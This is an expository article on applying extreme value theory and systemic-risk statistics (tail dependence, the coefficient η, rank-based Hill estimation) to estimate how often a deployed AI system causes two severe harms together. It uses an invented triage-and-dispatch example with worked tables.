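# Estimating how often a deployed AI system causes a severe joint failure: what extreme-value methods for systemic risk can and cannot say

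## The rate of a joint failure and why it must be extrapolated

A joint failure is an event in which two serious harms from an AI system occur together. Its rate is the expected number of such events per unit of use, such as a day of service or a million queries. Severe joint failures are so rare that a developer or regulator may have to estimate their rate before any have been observed, using only records of milder events. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest observations in a sample, provides methods for extrapolating from milder events to severe ones. Statisticians who study systemic risk, the danger that many parts of a financial system fail together, have extended these methods to pairs of losses.

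Safety engineers usually define risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply that definition to AI. They find that most published estimates only measure what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but doesn't measure harm or likelihood. They also find that attempts to put probabilities on AI risks tend to overlook how the events depend on one another. That dependence is most of the difficulty in estimating the rate of a joint failure, because two harms with well-known individual rates might almost never coincide, or might coincide nearly every time.

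### How two harms come to coincide

Counting joint failures requires a unit of exposure (the denominator of the rate), a score for each of the two harms, and a severe level for each score. A joint failure occurs when both scores pass their severe levels within the same unit.

That definition covers failures that arise in very different ways. One system can do two kinds of harm. For example, a medical model might rank an urgent patient too low and, on the same day, send an ambulance to the wrong side of the city. The same model can also fail for two users, since two hospitals running identical software will probably misjudge the same unusual case in the same way. One failure can also cause another, as when bad triage fills an emergency department, ambulances queue outside it, and the dispatcher runs out of vehicles.

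Banking has counterparts to the cascade and to the shared model. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) distinguish two kinds of systemic institution. Some are so large and interconnected that their distress spills over to others, while others are "systemic as part of a herd". They argue that a hundred firms that act identically can be as dangerous as one merged giant. Their example is the American savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, when the lenders threatened the system as a group, although no single lender did.

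The joint rate alone cannot distinguish these histories, because it measures only how often both scores are high, not which harm came first or whether one caused the other. An engineer who wants to lower the rate needs to know which history occurred, because isolating two services from each other stops a cascade but doesn't fix a defect in the model they share. The choice of unit also affects the count. If the unit is one region on one day, a cascade that runs past midnight may be split across two units and not be counted, while a model that fails in two regions at once is recorded as two unrelated bad days.

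### A running example

In this invented example with round numbers, one AI model serves both hospital triage, which decides who needs care first, and ambulance dispatch. The unit of exposure is a service-day, meaning one region on one day, and the operator has a record of 10,000 of them. Each service-day has one severity score for triage and another for dispatch. A severity score is a continuous number for how bad an outcome was, or how close the system came to a bad one. Because the scores include near misses, the record is useful even before the first disaster, when a yes-or-no log of disasters would still be blank.

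Statisticians describe positions on such a scale by quantiles. The 95 percent quantile of the triage score is the value that the score stays below on 95 percent of days. For rare events, it is easier to use the probability of exceeding a value, so "level p" will mean the threshold that a score exceeds with probability p. A smaller p means a more severe threshold. In the example, each score exceeds its 5 percent level on 500 of the 10,000 days, and both exceed their levels on 80 days.

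If the two scores were independent, both would pass their thresholds on 5 percent of 5 percent of days, which is 25 days. If they were completely dependent, so that the worst triage days were always the worst dispatch days, both would pass on 500 days. The observed count of 80 is well above 25, since chance alone would move that expected count by about five either way, at least if the days are independent of one another. A day with bad triage has a 16 percent chance of bad dispatch, compared with 5 percent for any given day.

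Multiplying two single rates can greatly underestimate the joint rate when both events depend on the same condition. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an AI agent attempts a task in two steps. A hidden condition holds with probability r, and the agent succeeds at every attempt when it holds and at none when it does not. Each step, tested separately, has success probability r, so multiplying gives r², but the agent actually completes both steps with probability r. If r is one in a thousand, the product is a thousand times too small.

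Now the operator extends the service to 200 regions, which makes 73,000 service-days a year. The operator wants to know how often both scores will pass their 1-in-2,000 levels (p = 0.0005) on the same day.

The expected number of failures is the rate per unit multiplied by the number of units. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this to language models, multiplying the failure probability per query by the number of queries. The paper repeats the calculation under three nested definitions of failure, from harmful outputs only to a broad definition that includes gibberish, because the forecast depends on the definition used to measure the rate. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) makes the severity threshold explicit by reporting errors per million queries above each of six thresholds. At the threshold it labels catastrophic, the open-weight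 models it tested ranged from roughly 3,000 events per million to about 63,000. The highest rate is about 6 percent, which suggests that "catastrophic" here marks a point on a scale of wrong answers rather than a disaster. Rates of that size are also easy to measure directly from test data, unlike the rate of a severe joint failure.

### Return periods, intermediate levels and extreme levels

Engineers often express a level by its return period, which is 1/p. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) gives the standard interpretation, that the matching threshold, or return level, is expected to be exceeded once every T units of time, where T is the return period. The 1-in-2,000 level has a return period of 2,000 service-days. That is about five and a half years for a single region but ten days across 200 regions, so each score will pass the level some 36 or 37 times a year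 somewhere in the service. The operator will therefore routinely see events that seem remote to any one hospital, and the only uncertainty is how often the two kinds of bad day coincide.

An intermediate level is high enough to be in the tail of the scores but low enough that many scores exceed it. The 5 percent level, with 500 exceedances, is one example. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, write k for the number of exceedances an analyst uses out of n observations, and describe the choice of k as a trade-off between bias and variance. A small k makes the estimate noisy, while a large k can bias it by including ordinary days, which may follow a different pattern from bad ones.

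An extreme level is one that the data exceed about once or never. Formally, *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) counts a level as extreme when the expected number of exceedances (the sample size n times the exceedance probability p) approaches a finite constant as n grows. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) singles out the case where that constant is at most one, so that the level lies near or beyond the largest observation. For example, Cai and Musta (2017), in *Estimation of the marginal expected shortfall under asymptotic independence*, study daily rainfall at two Dutch weather stations 32 kilometres apart, where heavy rain at both could flood the area. They ask about a rainfall level expected to be exceeded at one station once in 100 years, but their record has 9,605 days, or about 26 years.

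In the running example, we expect a single score to exceed its 1-in-2,000 level about five times in 10,000 days, which is borderline for estimating the rate by counting. Unless the two scores are very strongly dependent, they exceed their levels together far too rarely to estimate the joint rate this way, so it must be extrapolated.

### What a clean record can show

The obvious way to estimate the rate is to count the days on which both scores passed their 1-in-2,000 levels. Suppose a record of n days has none. If the true rate is q per day and the days are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n, so we can conclude from the count only that the rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

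Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this formula to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications, and recommended it for any series longer than 30. Drug regulators also require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety. The review warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is, which happens when people read an upper limit as an estimate.

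For 10,000 service-days without a joint failure, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 10,000, or about 22 joint failures a year over 73,000 service-days. Without this record, the limit was already 36.5 a year, because both scores cannot pass their levels together more often than either one passes its own. If the scores were independent, a joint failure would occur about once in 55 years.

| Days on which both scores pass | If independent | In the record | If completely dependent |
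|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, 10,000 service-days | 25 | 80 | 500 |
| 1-in-2,000 level, 10,000 service-days | 0.0025 | 0 (supposed) | 5 |
| 1-in-2,000 level, one year in 200 regions | 0.018 | not yet known | 36.5 |

Waiting for more data is slow. To lower the limit to one joint failure a year by counting alone, the operator needs 219,000 service-days without a joint failure, which takes three years of running in all 200 regions. Lowering it to one per decade takes thirty years, and the model would have to stay the same throughout. Observing a first joint failure would still leave the rate uncertain. One in 10,000 service-days is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any rate from about one every five years in the full service up to the ceiling.

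Simulations by Cai and Musta show when counting stops working for a closely related quantity, the average of one loss given that the other is extreme. With 5,000 observations and a level that ten of them were expected to exceed, a plain average over the ten worst cases was usable. It varied more than an estimate extrapolated from 200 cases but had slightly less bias. At levels with one expected exceedance, or a tenth of one, only the extrapolated estimate was available, and its variance grew.

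For AI agents, the number of later attempts that a clean test record can cover also depends on whether attempts build on each other. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps, where the agent failed all ten tests of each step. From this record, they calculate how many later attempts the agent can make while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The answer is up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this.

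### Why the methods come from finance, and why AI needs something like them

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators mainly assessed each bank by itself. In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010) argue that such rules can deal properly with individual risks and still leave the system fragile, because the wider economy suffers when many banks run short of capital together. They contrast Barings, a British bank whose collapse in 1995 had little effect on others, with Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008. During and after the crisis, economists proposed measures of joint extremes, including CoVaR and the marginal expected shortfall (MES), which both describe one party's losses given that another is in distress.

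Acharya and colleagues faced the same gap in the data. They treat systemic crises as events that happen once or twice a decade, and use the worst 5 percent of market days, which they call "moderately bad days", to draw inferences about them. A firm's average loss on those days, together with its leverage, helped predict which firms did worst in the crisis. The firm's own volatility and tail losses had little explanatory power. This is decent support for looking at joint behaviour in the moderate tail, but it comes from one crisis and concerns which firms suffered most in it, which is easier to estimate than how often crises happen.

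With deployed AI, the gap is mostly one of volume. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They use extreme value theory to forecast rare behaviours across part of that gap. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By the 3/n rule, a test of 1,000 queries with no failure is still consistent with up to three million failures a day at a billion daily queries. This estimate covers only single failures and generously assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones.

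Engelke and colleagues point out that regions without data contain no information, so any statistical guarantee about them needs further assumptions. Extreme value theory assumes that tails have a regular shape, which is already visible in moderately large observations. For the triage and dispatch scores, this assumption must cover the chance of bad dispatch on a day of bad triage, which is 16 percent at the 5 percent level but is needed at a level a hundred times rarer. That chance might hold steady as the level becomes more extreme, or it might sink towards zero, which statisticians call asymptotic independence. Even then, Cai and Musta stress, joint extremes can be far more common than they would be if the scores were independent.

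## Asymptotic independence and the coefficient of tail dependence

Let χ(p) be the chance that the dispatch score passes its level p on a day when the triage score passes its own level p. It equals the joint exceedance probability divided by p, and in the running example χ(0.05) is 16 percent. Dependence at extreme levels is described by the limit of χ(p) as p shrinks to zero. If the limit is a positive number χ, the scores are asymptotically dependent, and roughly that share of the worst triage days will be equally bad dispatch days, however severe the level. If the limit is zero, the scores are asymptotically independent.

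A limit of zero is a much weaker condition than independence. For independent scores, χ(p) equals p. Suppose instead that χ(p) is the square root of p. At the 1-in-10,000 level it is then 1 percent, which is 100 times what independence would give. At the 1-in-a-million level it is 0.1 percent, which is 1,000 times what independence would give. As p approaches zero, χ(p) does too, but the factor by which assuming independence understates it grows without limit.

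Classical extreme value theory does not capture this difference. Draisma, Drees and colleagues (2004) point out in *Bivariate tail estimation* that the theory's approximation to the joint exceedance probability is zero for every asymptotically independent pair, whether or not the two variables are associated. This limitation matters because asymptotic independence is common in real data, according to de Carvalho and Ramos's (2012) review of the field, *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*.

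### Ledford and Tawn's condition

Since χ is zero for all these pairs, a second number has to tell them apart. Ledford and Tawn introduced one in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values* (1996) and developed it in a paper of 1997. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, motivate it by comparing two known cases. The joint exceedance probability shrinks in proportion to p under asymptotic dependence, and in proportion to p² under exact independence. Ledford and Tawn's condition allows other powers as well:

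P(both scores pass level p) = L(1/p) × p^(1/η)

Here η is the coefficient of tail dependence, which lies between 0 and 1. L is a slowly varying factor, meaning that L(rt)/L(t) approaches 1 as t grows, for any fixed r. A constant is slowly varying, and so is a logarithm. Dividing by p gives the conditional chance, χ(p) = L(1/p) × p^(1/η − 1). If L is treated as constant, η determines how much rarer joint exceedances become each time p falls tenfold:

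| η | Joint probability divided by | Conditional chance divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 21.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 316 | 32 |

Asymptotic dependence implies η = 1. The reverse is almost true, but as *Max-infinitely divisible models and inference for spatial extremes* (2018) notes, a pair with η = 1 is still asymptotically independent if L falls to zero. The conditional chance then falls extremely slowly, for example in proportion to 1/log(1/p).

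When η is between 1/2 and 1, the scores are asymptotically independent but positively associated. In the square-root example, η is 2/3. This range matters most for two services that share a model.

Independent scores have η = 1/2, but so do some dependent ones. Draisma and colleagues use the Morgenstern distribution as a test case, with its dependence parameter set to 0.75. Its joint probability approaches 1.75p², so joint extremes at very severe levels are about 75 percent more frequent than under independence. This excess doesn't change η because it is a constant factor.

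When the coefficient of tail dependence is below 1/2, an extreme value of one score makes an extreme value of the other less likely. This could happen if staff responded to a very bad triage day by taking dispatch away from the model.

Some authors instead report 2η − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 like a correlation and equals the ordinary correlation when the pair is Gaussian.

A count at one level cannot determine η. The 16 percent in the running example would fit η = 1 with L constant at 0.16, in which case the conditional chance never falls, but it would fit η = 0.62 with L equal to 1 just as well. Distinguishing the two requires seeing how the joint count changes from level to level.

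### Unequal levels and the function c(x, y)

So far both scores have had the same level, but an operator might care more about a day on which triage passes its 1-in-100 level and dispatch its 1-in-200 level. Let Q(px, py) be the probability that triage passes level px and dispatch passes level py. Draisma and colleagues assume that the ratio Q(px, py)/Q(p, p) approaches a limit c(x, y) as p shrinks. This limit describes how the joint probability changes when one or both thresholds move. For example, c(1, 1/2) is the fraction of joint exceedances that remain when the dispatch level becomes twice as rare.

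Scaling both x and y by the same number a multiplies c by a^(1/η), a property that mathematicians call homogeneity of order 1/η. The reason is short. The ratio Q(pax, pay)/Q(p, p) is the product of two ratios:

Q(pax, pay)/Q(pa, pa) × Q(pa, pa)/Q(p, p)

As p shrinks, pa shrinks too, so the first ratio approaches c(x, y). The second ratio compares two pairs of equal levels, a factor of a apart. By Ledford and Tawn's condition, it approaches a^(1/η) because the slowly varying factors cancel. The shape of c therefore stays the same throughout the tail and η alone sets its scale, which lets us extrapolate from intermediate levels to extreme ones.

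Cai and Musta divide by p^(1/η) rather than by Q(p, p), as do two recent papers on conditional risk measures, *CoVaR under Asymptotic Independence* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2026) and *Estimations of Extreme CoVaR and CoES under Asymptotic Independence* (Zhong, 2026). Homogeneity still holds, but their methods need a positive limit, which exists only if L converges to a positive constant. That constant is then c(1, 1).

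In any version, the condition describes only the region where both variables are large, a limitation noted in *Modelling across extremal dependence classes* (2014). This is the right region for a joint failure as defined here, but it excludes days when triage is catastrophic and dispatch is only mediocre. Under asymptotic independence, most of the worst triage days will be like this.

### Three pairs worked through

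For independent scores, the joint probability is p², the conditional probability is p, and c(x, y) = xy. Halving the probability of exceeding either one of the thresholds therefore halves the joint probability.

The usual benchmark is a pair of jointly normal scores, each standard normal, with correlation ρ strictly between −1 and 1. On a day when the triage score equals a large value z, the dispatch score has mean ρz and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To reach z as well, it has to exceed its mean by (1 − ρ)z. That gap grows with z while the standard deviation stays fixed, so the chance that the dispatch score also reaches z falls to zero. Sibuya observed in 1960 that this happens for every correlation below 1, so the scores are asymptotically independent even at ρ = 0.95.

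Draisma and colleagues give η = (1 + ρ)/2 and c(x, y) = (xy)^(1/(1+ρ)) for this pair. With ρ = 0.5, η is 0.75, and numerical integration of the Gaussian density gives these probabilities:

| Level p | Joint probability | Conditional chance | Joint probability relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0122 | 24.4% | 5 times |
| 0.001 | 0.0000543 | 5.4% | 54 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.000000102 | 1.0% | about 1,000 times |

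An analyst who saw only the first row might treat 24 percent as constant, although it is more than twenty times too high for the last row. Assuming independence would instead give an estimate a thousand times too low.

The slowly varying factor also affects these numbers. For ρ = 0.5, the joint probability behaves like a constant times p^(4/3), divided by the cube root of log(1/p). Because of that logarithm, the joint probability falls as if η were 0.72 between the first two rows and 0.73 between the last two. These values approach 0.75 very slowly. In Draisma and colleagues' expansion, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/p), so moving from p = 0.05 to p = 0.00001 reduces it to about a quarter. The logarithm also makes L fall to zero, so a positively correlated Gaussian pair fails the stricter version of the condition in Cai and Musta's paper.

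Their own example has the same η but a quite different mechanism. It uses three independent Pareto variables. A Pareto variable with parameter θ exceeds x with probability x^(−1/θ). Z₁ has parameter 0.3, while Z₂ and Z₃ have parameter 0.4 and therefore heavier tails. One score is the larger of Z₁ and Z₂, and the other is the larger of Z₁ and Z₃. In the running example, Z₁ could be a fault in the shared model, and Z₂ and Z₃ could be problems specific to triage and dispatch, respectively.

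The heavier private tails account for nearly all exceedances of a single score, so the threshold for level p is about p^(−0.4). The shared variable exceeds that threshold with probability p^(0.4/0.3) = p^(4/3). Two separate private shocks both exceed it with probability of only about p², so the shared variable causes almost all the joint exceedances. Therefore η = 3/4, the ratio of the shared parameter to the private one, and the conditional chance is close to p^(1/3).

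At the three levels in the table, the exact conditional chances for this pair are 28 percent, 8.9 percent and 2.1 percent. At the most extreme level, joint exceedances are twice as frequent as for the Gaussian pair, even though η is the same. The two pairs also differ when the thresholds are unequal. If only the dispatch threshold is raised, so that exceedances of it are half as frequent, 63 percent of the Gaussian pair's joint exceedances remain, but only 40 percent of the shared-Pareto pair's. For the shared-Pareto pair, c(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, raised to the power 4/3, because a shared shock large enough to pass the higher threshold also passes the lower one.

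If Z₁ also had parameter 0.4, the scores would be asymptotically dependent. Z₁ would cause half of all exceedances of each score at high levels, and the conditional chance would settle at 50 percent. A shared cause too rare to show in moderate data can also produce asymptotic dependence.

### Why correlation does not determine the regime

The Gaussian formula gives η from the correlation only if the scores are jointly Gaussian in the tail. Scores that follow a Student's t distribution, for example, behave differently. A t-distributed pair arises from a Gaussian pair by multiplying both scores by the same random factor, which is occasionally very large. A large factor stretches both scores at once, and this is enough to make them asymptotically dependent. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the conditional chance settles at about 25 percent. It still settles at about 8 percent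 when the correlation is zero, whereas for a Gaussian pair it goes to zero even when the correlation is 0.95.

Correlation averages over all days, so it mostly reflects ordinary ones. Two systems might move together all year because both are busier in winter, yet have unrelated disasters. Others might look unrelated on most days but fail together whenever a shared supplier fails. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, used counterexamples to refute several common beliefs about correlation. They traced the mistakes to the assumption that all risks behave like elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. The t distribution is also elliptical, so correlation is an unreliable guide to joint extremes even within that family.

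### Estimating η from ranks

Cai and Musta use an estimator that Draisma and colleagues adapted from Ledford and Tawn, as does Zhong. It works as follows for the operator's 10,000 service-days.

1. Rank the days by triage score, from 1 for the mildest to 10,000 for the worst. Rank them separately by dispatch score.
2. Replace each rank R by (n + 1)/(n + 1 − R), where n is the number of days. The worst day gets 10,001 and the 500th worst gets about 20. The result is roughly the return period, in service-days, of a score that bad.
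3. For each day, keep the smaller of the two values and call it T. A day that was 20th worst for triage (a value of 500) and 400th worst for dispatch (a value of 25) has T = 25.
4. Take the k largest values of T, divide each by the next largest value after them, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The average is the estimate of η.

The third step reduces the two-variable problem to one variable, T. T exceeds a value t only when both scores pass level 1/t, which has probability L(t) × t^(−1/η). T is therefore heavy-tailed with tail index η. The fourth step estimates η with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring a tail index. It works because, for an exact power tail, the logarithm of the ratio of an exceedance to its threshold averages η.

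The method uses only ranks, so any rescaling of the severity scores that preserves their order leaves the estimate unchanged. This is convenient when the scores have no natural unit. (Correlation lacks this property, and taking logarithms of the scores would change it.)

Draisma and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the estimate has a standard error of η/√k when η is below 1. The operator's 80 joint exceedances suggest a k of about 80. If the true η were 0.75, the standard error would be 0.08, and a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.91. De Carvalho and Ramos warn that applying the one-variable theory directly to T understates the uncertainty, because the ranks only approximate the true probabilities. Draisma and colleagues' theorem accounts for the ranking but assumes that days are independent.

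### Telling 0.9 from 1

The conditional chance eventually reaches zero when η is 0.9, but usually not when η is 1. The two cases are nearly indistinguishable in a record of 10,000 days. Suppose two systems, one with η = 1 and the other with η = 0.9, each have a constant L and a conditional chance of 16 percent at the 5 percent level. At the 1-in-200 level, the first system would have about 8 joint exceedances in the record and the second about 6, a difference no larger than the two or three by which chance alone moves either count.

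A formal test does little better. Kiriliouk and colleagues describe one that rejects the hypothesis η = 1 if the estimate is too far below 1. With the Hill estimator, k = 80 and a limiting conditional chance of 16 percent, the 5 percent critical value is about 0.84 according to large-sample formulas. If η were really 0.9, the test would reject asymptotic dependence only about one time in four. Raising that to four times in five would require nearly 500 joint exceedances, which would take some 60,000 service-days to accumulate at the 5 percent exceedance level.

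The operator could instead lower the threshold to get more joint exceedances from the same record, but this introduces bias. Draisma and colleagues simulated 250 samples of 1,000 pairs from each of several distributions. For a logistic extreme-value pair, which is asymptotically dependent and so has η = 1, the Hill estimates averaged 0.87 with the 40 largest values of T and 0.82 with the 120 largest. With the 120 largest, the test wrongly rejected η = 1 in more than nine samples out of ten. For a Gaussian pair with a true η of 0.8, the estimates averaged 0.73 or 0.74.

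Fitting the tail of T by maximum likelihood instead gave less bias but more scatter. With the 80 largest values, this method correctly retained η = 1 for the logistic pair in 81 to 86 percent of samples, but wrongly retained it for the Gaussian pair in more than a third. One version of a test based on a third estimator, Peng's, had very little power. With 40 or 80 values, it retained η = 1 for the Morgenstern pair whenever the calculation succeeded, although the true value was 0.5.

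For daily rain at their two Dutch stations, Cai and Musta estimated η = 0.835 with k = 200. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.06, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the estimate and 1. But bias could account for the whole gap, because the logistic pair in these simulations produced averages just as low with a true η of 1.

Real data can give clearer results when the dependence is far from the boundary. Kiriliouk and colleagues tested 729 weekly returns of three American stocks from 2000 to 2013. For the two banks, JP Morgan and Citibank, they could not reject asymptotic dependence at any threshold. For JP Morgan and the technology company IBM they rejected it at every threshold, and for Citibank and IBM the result depended on the threshold. Draisma and colleagues found that tests disagreed about wave heights and water levels in storms off the Dutch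 coast. The maximum likelihood test rejected asymptotic dependence over the range of thresholds where its estimates were most stable, while Peng's test did not. They judged asymptotic independence plausible, partly because of how the tests had performed in their simulations. An earlier study of whether the sea wall at Petten would fail had assumed asymptotic dependence.

Kiriliouk and colleagues also describe tests that take asymptotic independence as the null hypothesis. With few joint extremes, tests of either kind will tend not to reject their null hypothesis, so the result depends on which one the analyst chose. A safety case should probably start from asymptotic dependence, because a short record then cannot by itself justify assuming that the conditional chance of a second failure falls toward zero as severity increases.

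## Extrapolating a joint failure rate to extreme levels

On 80 of the operator's 10,000 service-days, both scores passed their 5 percent levels, which is a joint rate of 0.008. The operator wants the joint rate at the 1-in-2,000 levels, which are a hundred times rarer. Ledford and Tawn's condition connects the two. Write q(p) for the probability that both scores pass level p, so that q(p) = L(1/p) × p^(1/η). If each level becomes d times rarer, then

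q(p/d) / q(p) = [L(d/p) / L(1/p)] × d^(−1/η)

Because L varies slowly, the ratio in brackets is close to 1 once p is small enough. Dropping it leaves the rule:

joint rate at the extreme level ≈ joint rate at the intermediate level ÷ d^(1/η)

If L is roughly constant, its value cancels because the observed rate already includes it. The rule therefore needs a count as well as an exponent. In *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances*, Lescart, Kiriliouk and Naveau (2026) plot three simulated samples with the same η, whose extremes look weakly, moderately and strongly dependent, respectively.

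Ledford and Tawn proposed the power law and some ways to estimate η, but did not establish how those estimates behave in large samples. Draisma and colleagues established this in 2004 and also used the law to build an estimator of failure probabilities. They proved that the ratio of the estimate to the true probability approaches 1 as the sample grows, under both asymptotic dependence and asymptotic independence.

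The rule requires both levels to become rarer by the same factor, but the levels themselves can differ. To estimate how often triage passes its 1-in-10,000 level while dispatch passes its 1-in-1,000 level, the operator could start from the 1 percent level for triage and the 10 percent level for dispatch, again with d = 100. This stops working when the two levels are very far apart, because one of the starting levels is then reached on ordinary days. *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* (Wadsworth and Tawn, 2013) extends the theory to levels that become rarer at different rates.

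### From 80 bad days to a yearly rate

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose an intermediate level and divide it by the extreme level to get d. Here d is 0.05/0.0005 = 100.
2. Count the days on which both scores pass the intermediate level, and divide by the number of days. Here the result is 0.008.
3. Estimate η with the rank-based Hill estimator. Draisma and colleagues consider it natural to use about as many observations here as in the count, so k is about 80.
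4. Divide the joint rate by d^(1/η). Multiply by the units of exposure in a year, here 73,000 service-days, to get a yearly number.
5. Repeat from higher and lower intermediate levels to see whether the answer is stable.

The fourth step gives these results for five values of η:

| η | 0.008 divided by | Joint failures | Per year in 200 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 12,500 service-days | 5.8 |
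| 0.85 | 225 | 1 in 28,000 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 464 | 1 in 58,000 | 1.3 |
| 0.65 | 1,194 | 1 in 149,000 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1.25 million | 0.06 |

Raising η from 0.65 to 0.85 increases the estimated joint rate from 0.0000067 to 0.0000355, a factor of 5.3. The rate in the last row is still about three times the rate for independent scores, because the extrapolation preserves the proportional excess at the 5 percent level (80 days, compared with 25 under independence).

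For the fifth step, the operator can compare the counts at several levels with what each value of η predicts. If 80 days pass the 5 percent level, the expected counts elsewhere in the same record are:

| Level | η = 1 | η = 0.75 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 202 | 320 |
| 5% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2% | 32 | 24 | 13 |
| 1% | 16 | 9 | 3 |

A count of 9 varies by about three either way through chance alone, so the row for the 1 percent level can distinguish η = 1 from η = 0.5 fairly well but cannot reliably distinguish either from 0.75.

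### Ranks and score units

All these steps use only ranks and counts, so neither score needs a heavy tail. The Hill estimator requires a heavy-tailed variable, but here that variable is T, the smaller of the two return periods, and return periods are heavy-tailed whatever the score's distribution. A severity score bounded between 0 and 100 works as well as an unbounded one, provided the worst days don't all score exactly 100, which would tie their ranks.

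This convenience depends on defining the severe level as a probability. If the operator instead defines it in score units, such as an ambulance delay of more than 40 minutes, someone has to estimate how rare such a delay is, which requires a model of the single score's tail. This can be the harder part. Drees and de Haan (2011), in *Estimating failure probabilities*, analyse the corresponding problem in classical extreme value theory. They find that the error depends mainly on how accurately the single-variable tails are estimated, as long as the dependence is approximated at least as well as those tails.

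Draisma and colleagues had the same difficulty in their simulations. They drew samples of 1,000 pairs and estimated the probability of a joint failure whose true probability was 1 in 100,000. For Gaussian pairs, the fitted single-variable tails often had a finite upper limit. In many samples the failure region lay beyond that limit, so the estimated probability was zero. Transforming the variables to exponential ones first helped a lot, but several estimates were still zero.

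### Four premises

The estimate of 1.3 joint failures a year rests on four premises.

1. The scores measure closeness to the harms in question. A score built from near misses might stop tracking the harm near the top of its range.
2. The same power law holds from the intermediate level outward. A shared cause too rare to appear in the record could break it.
3. The observations come from one stable process that will continue. A model update could end that process overnight.
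4. The estimate of η is accurate enough for the decision at hand.

Only the fourth is mainly a matter of statistics, and it can fail even when the other three hold.

### Why the error grows with distance

The logarithm of the estimated rate is ln(0.008) − (1/η) × ln d, so a small error in η shifts it by about that error times (ln d)/η². The shift is zero at d = 1, where nothing is extrapolated, and grows as d increases further into the tail. Drees and Müller (2007), in *Modeling Dependencies in Large Claims*, compare this to leverage, where a small tilt in a fitted plane changes its height more at points farther out.

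With η = 0.75 and k = 80, the operator's 95 percent interval for η runs from 0.59 to 0.91, as before. The next table gives the ratio of the highest to the lowest estimated rate, for this interval and for the narrower range used above.

| Extreme level | d | η from 0.65 to 0.85 | η from 0.59 to 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 5.3 | 17 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 69 |

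At the 1-in-2,000 level, the interval for η translates into 0.22 to 3.8 joint failures a year, whereas a record with no joint failure at that level only shows that the rate is below about 22 a year. Extrapolation lowers the upper limit substantially, but it requires the other three premises. The resulting interval could be enough for an operator who only needs to rule out ten failures a year, but it is too wide for someone deciding between one a year and one every four years.

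Almost all of this uncertainty comes from η. On the log scale, the count of 80 contributes a standard error of 0.11, while η contributes 0.69. In *Robust and bias-corrected estimation of the probability of extreme failure sets*, Dutang, Goegebeur and Guillou (2015) prove that this holds more generally for their own estimator. Far enough into the tail, the relative error of the joint probability is the error in η multiplied by a factor that grows with ln d, and the error in the count no longer matters.

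Draisma and colleagues' proof of consistency requires the logarithm of the extrapolation factor to become negligible compared with the square root of the number of joint exceedances. For the operator, those numbers are 4.6 and 8.9. Their ratio is about one half, which is hardly negligible, although the theorem concerns a limit and sets no cut-off for a finite sample.

The operator needs about 300 joint exceedances for an estimate within a factor of two either way at 95 percent confidence. With a joint rate of 0.008, the expanded service would produce about 580 in its first year. Sampling error may therefore be temporary for a system with this much use, if the developer leaves the model unchanged for long enough.

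Draisma and colleagues also fit η by maximum likelihood. In their simulations, this estimator was less sensitive than the Hill estimator to the choice of threshold. But its standard error is larger, at (1 + η)/√k instead of η/√k. With 80 joint exceedances and η = 0.75, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.37 to above 1, which corresponds to rates from one joint failure in about 500 years to 5.8 a year.

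### Choosing the intermediate level

These intervals treat the intermediate level as given, but the analyst has to choose it, and a lower level gives a narrower interval. If η is 0.75 and the power law holds exactly, the 95 percent interval is about a factor of 7 either way when starting from the 2 percent level, 3.8 from the 5 percent level, and 2.7 from the 10 percent level. The last step narrows the interval even though it doubles d to 200, because the extra exceedances more than make up for the longer extrapolation. An analyst who picks the level with the narrowest interval will therefore end up using ordinary days, where the power law is least likely to hold.

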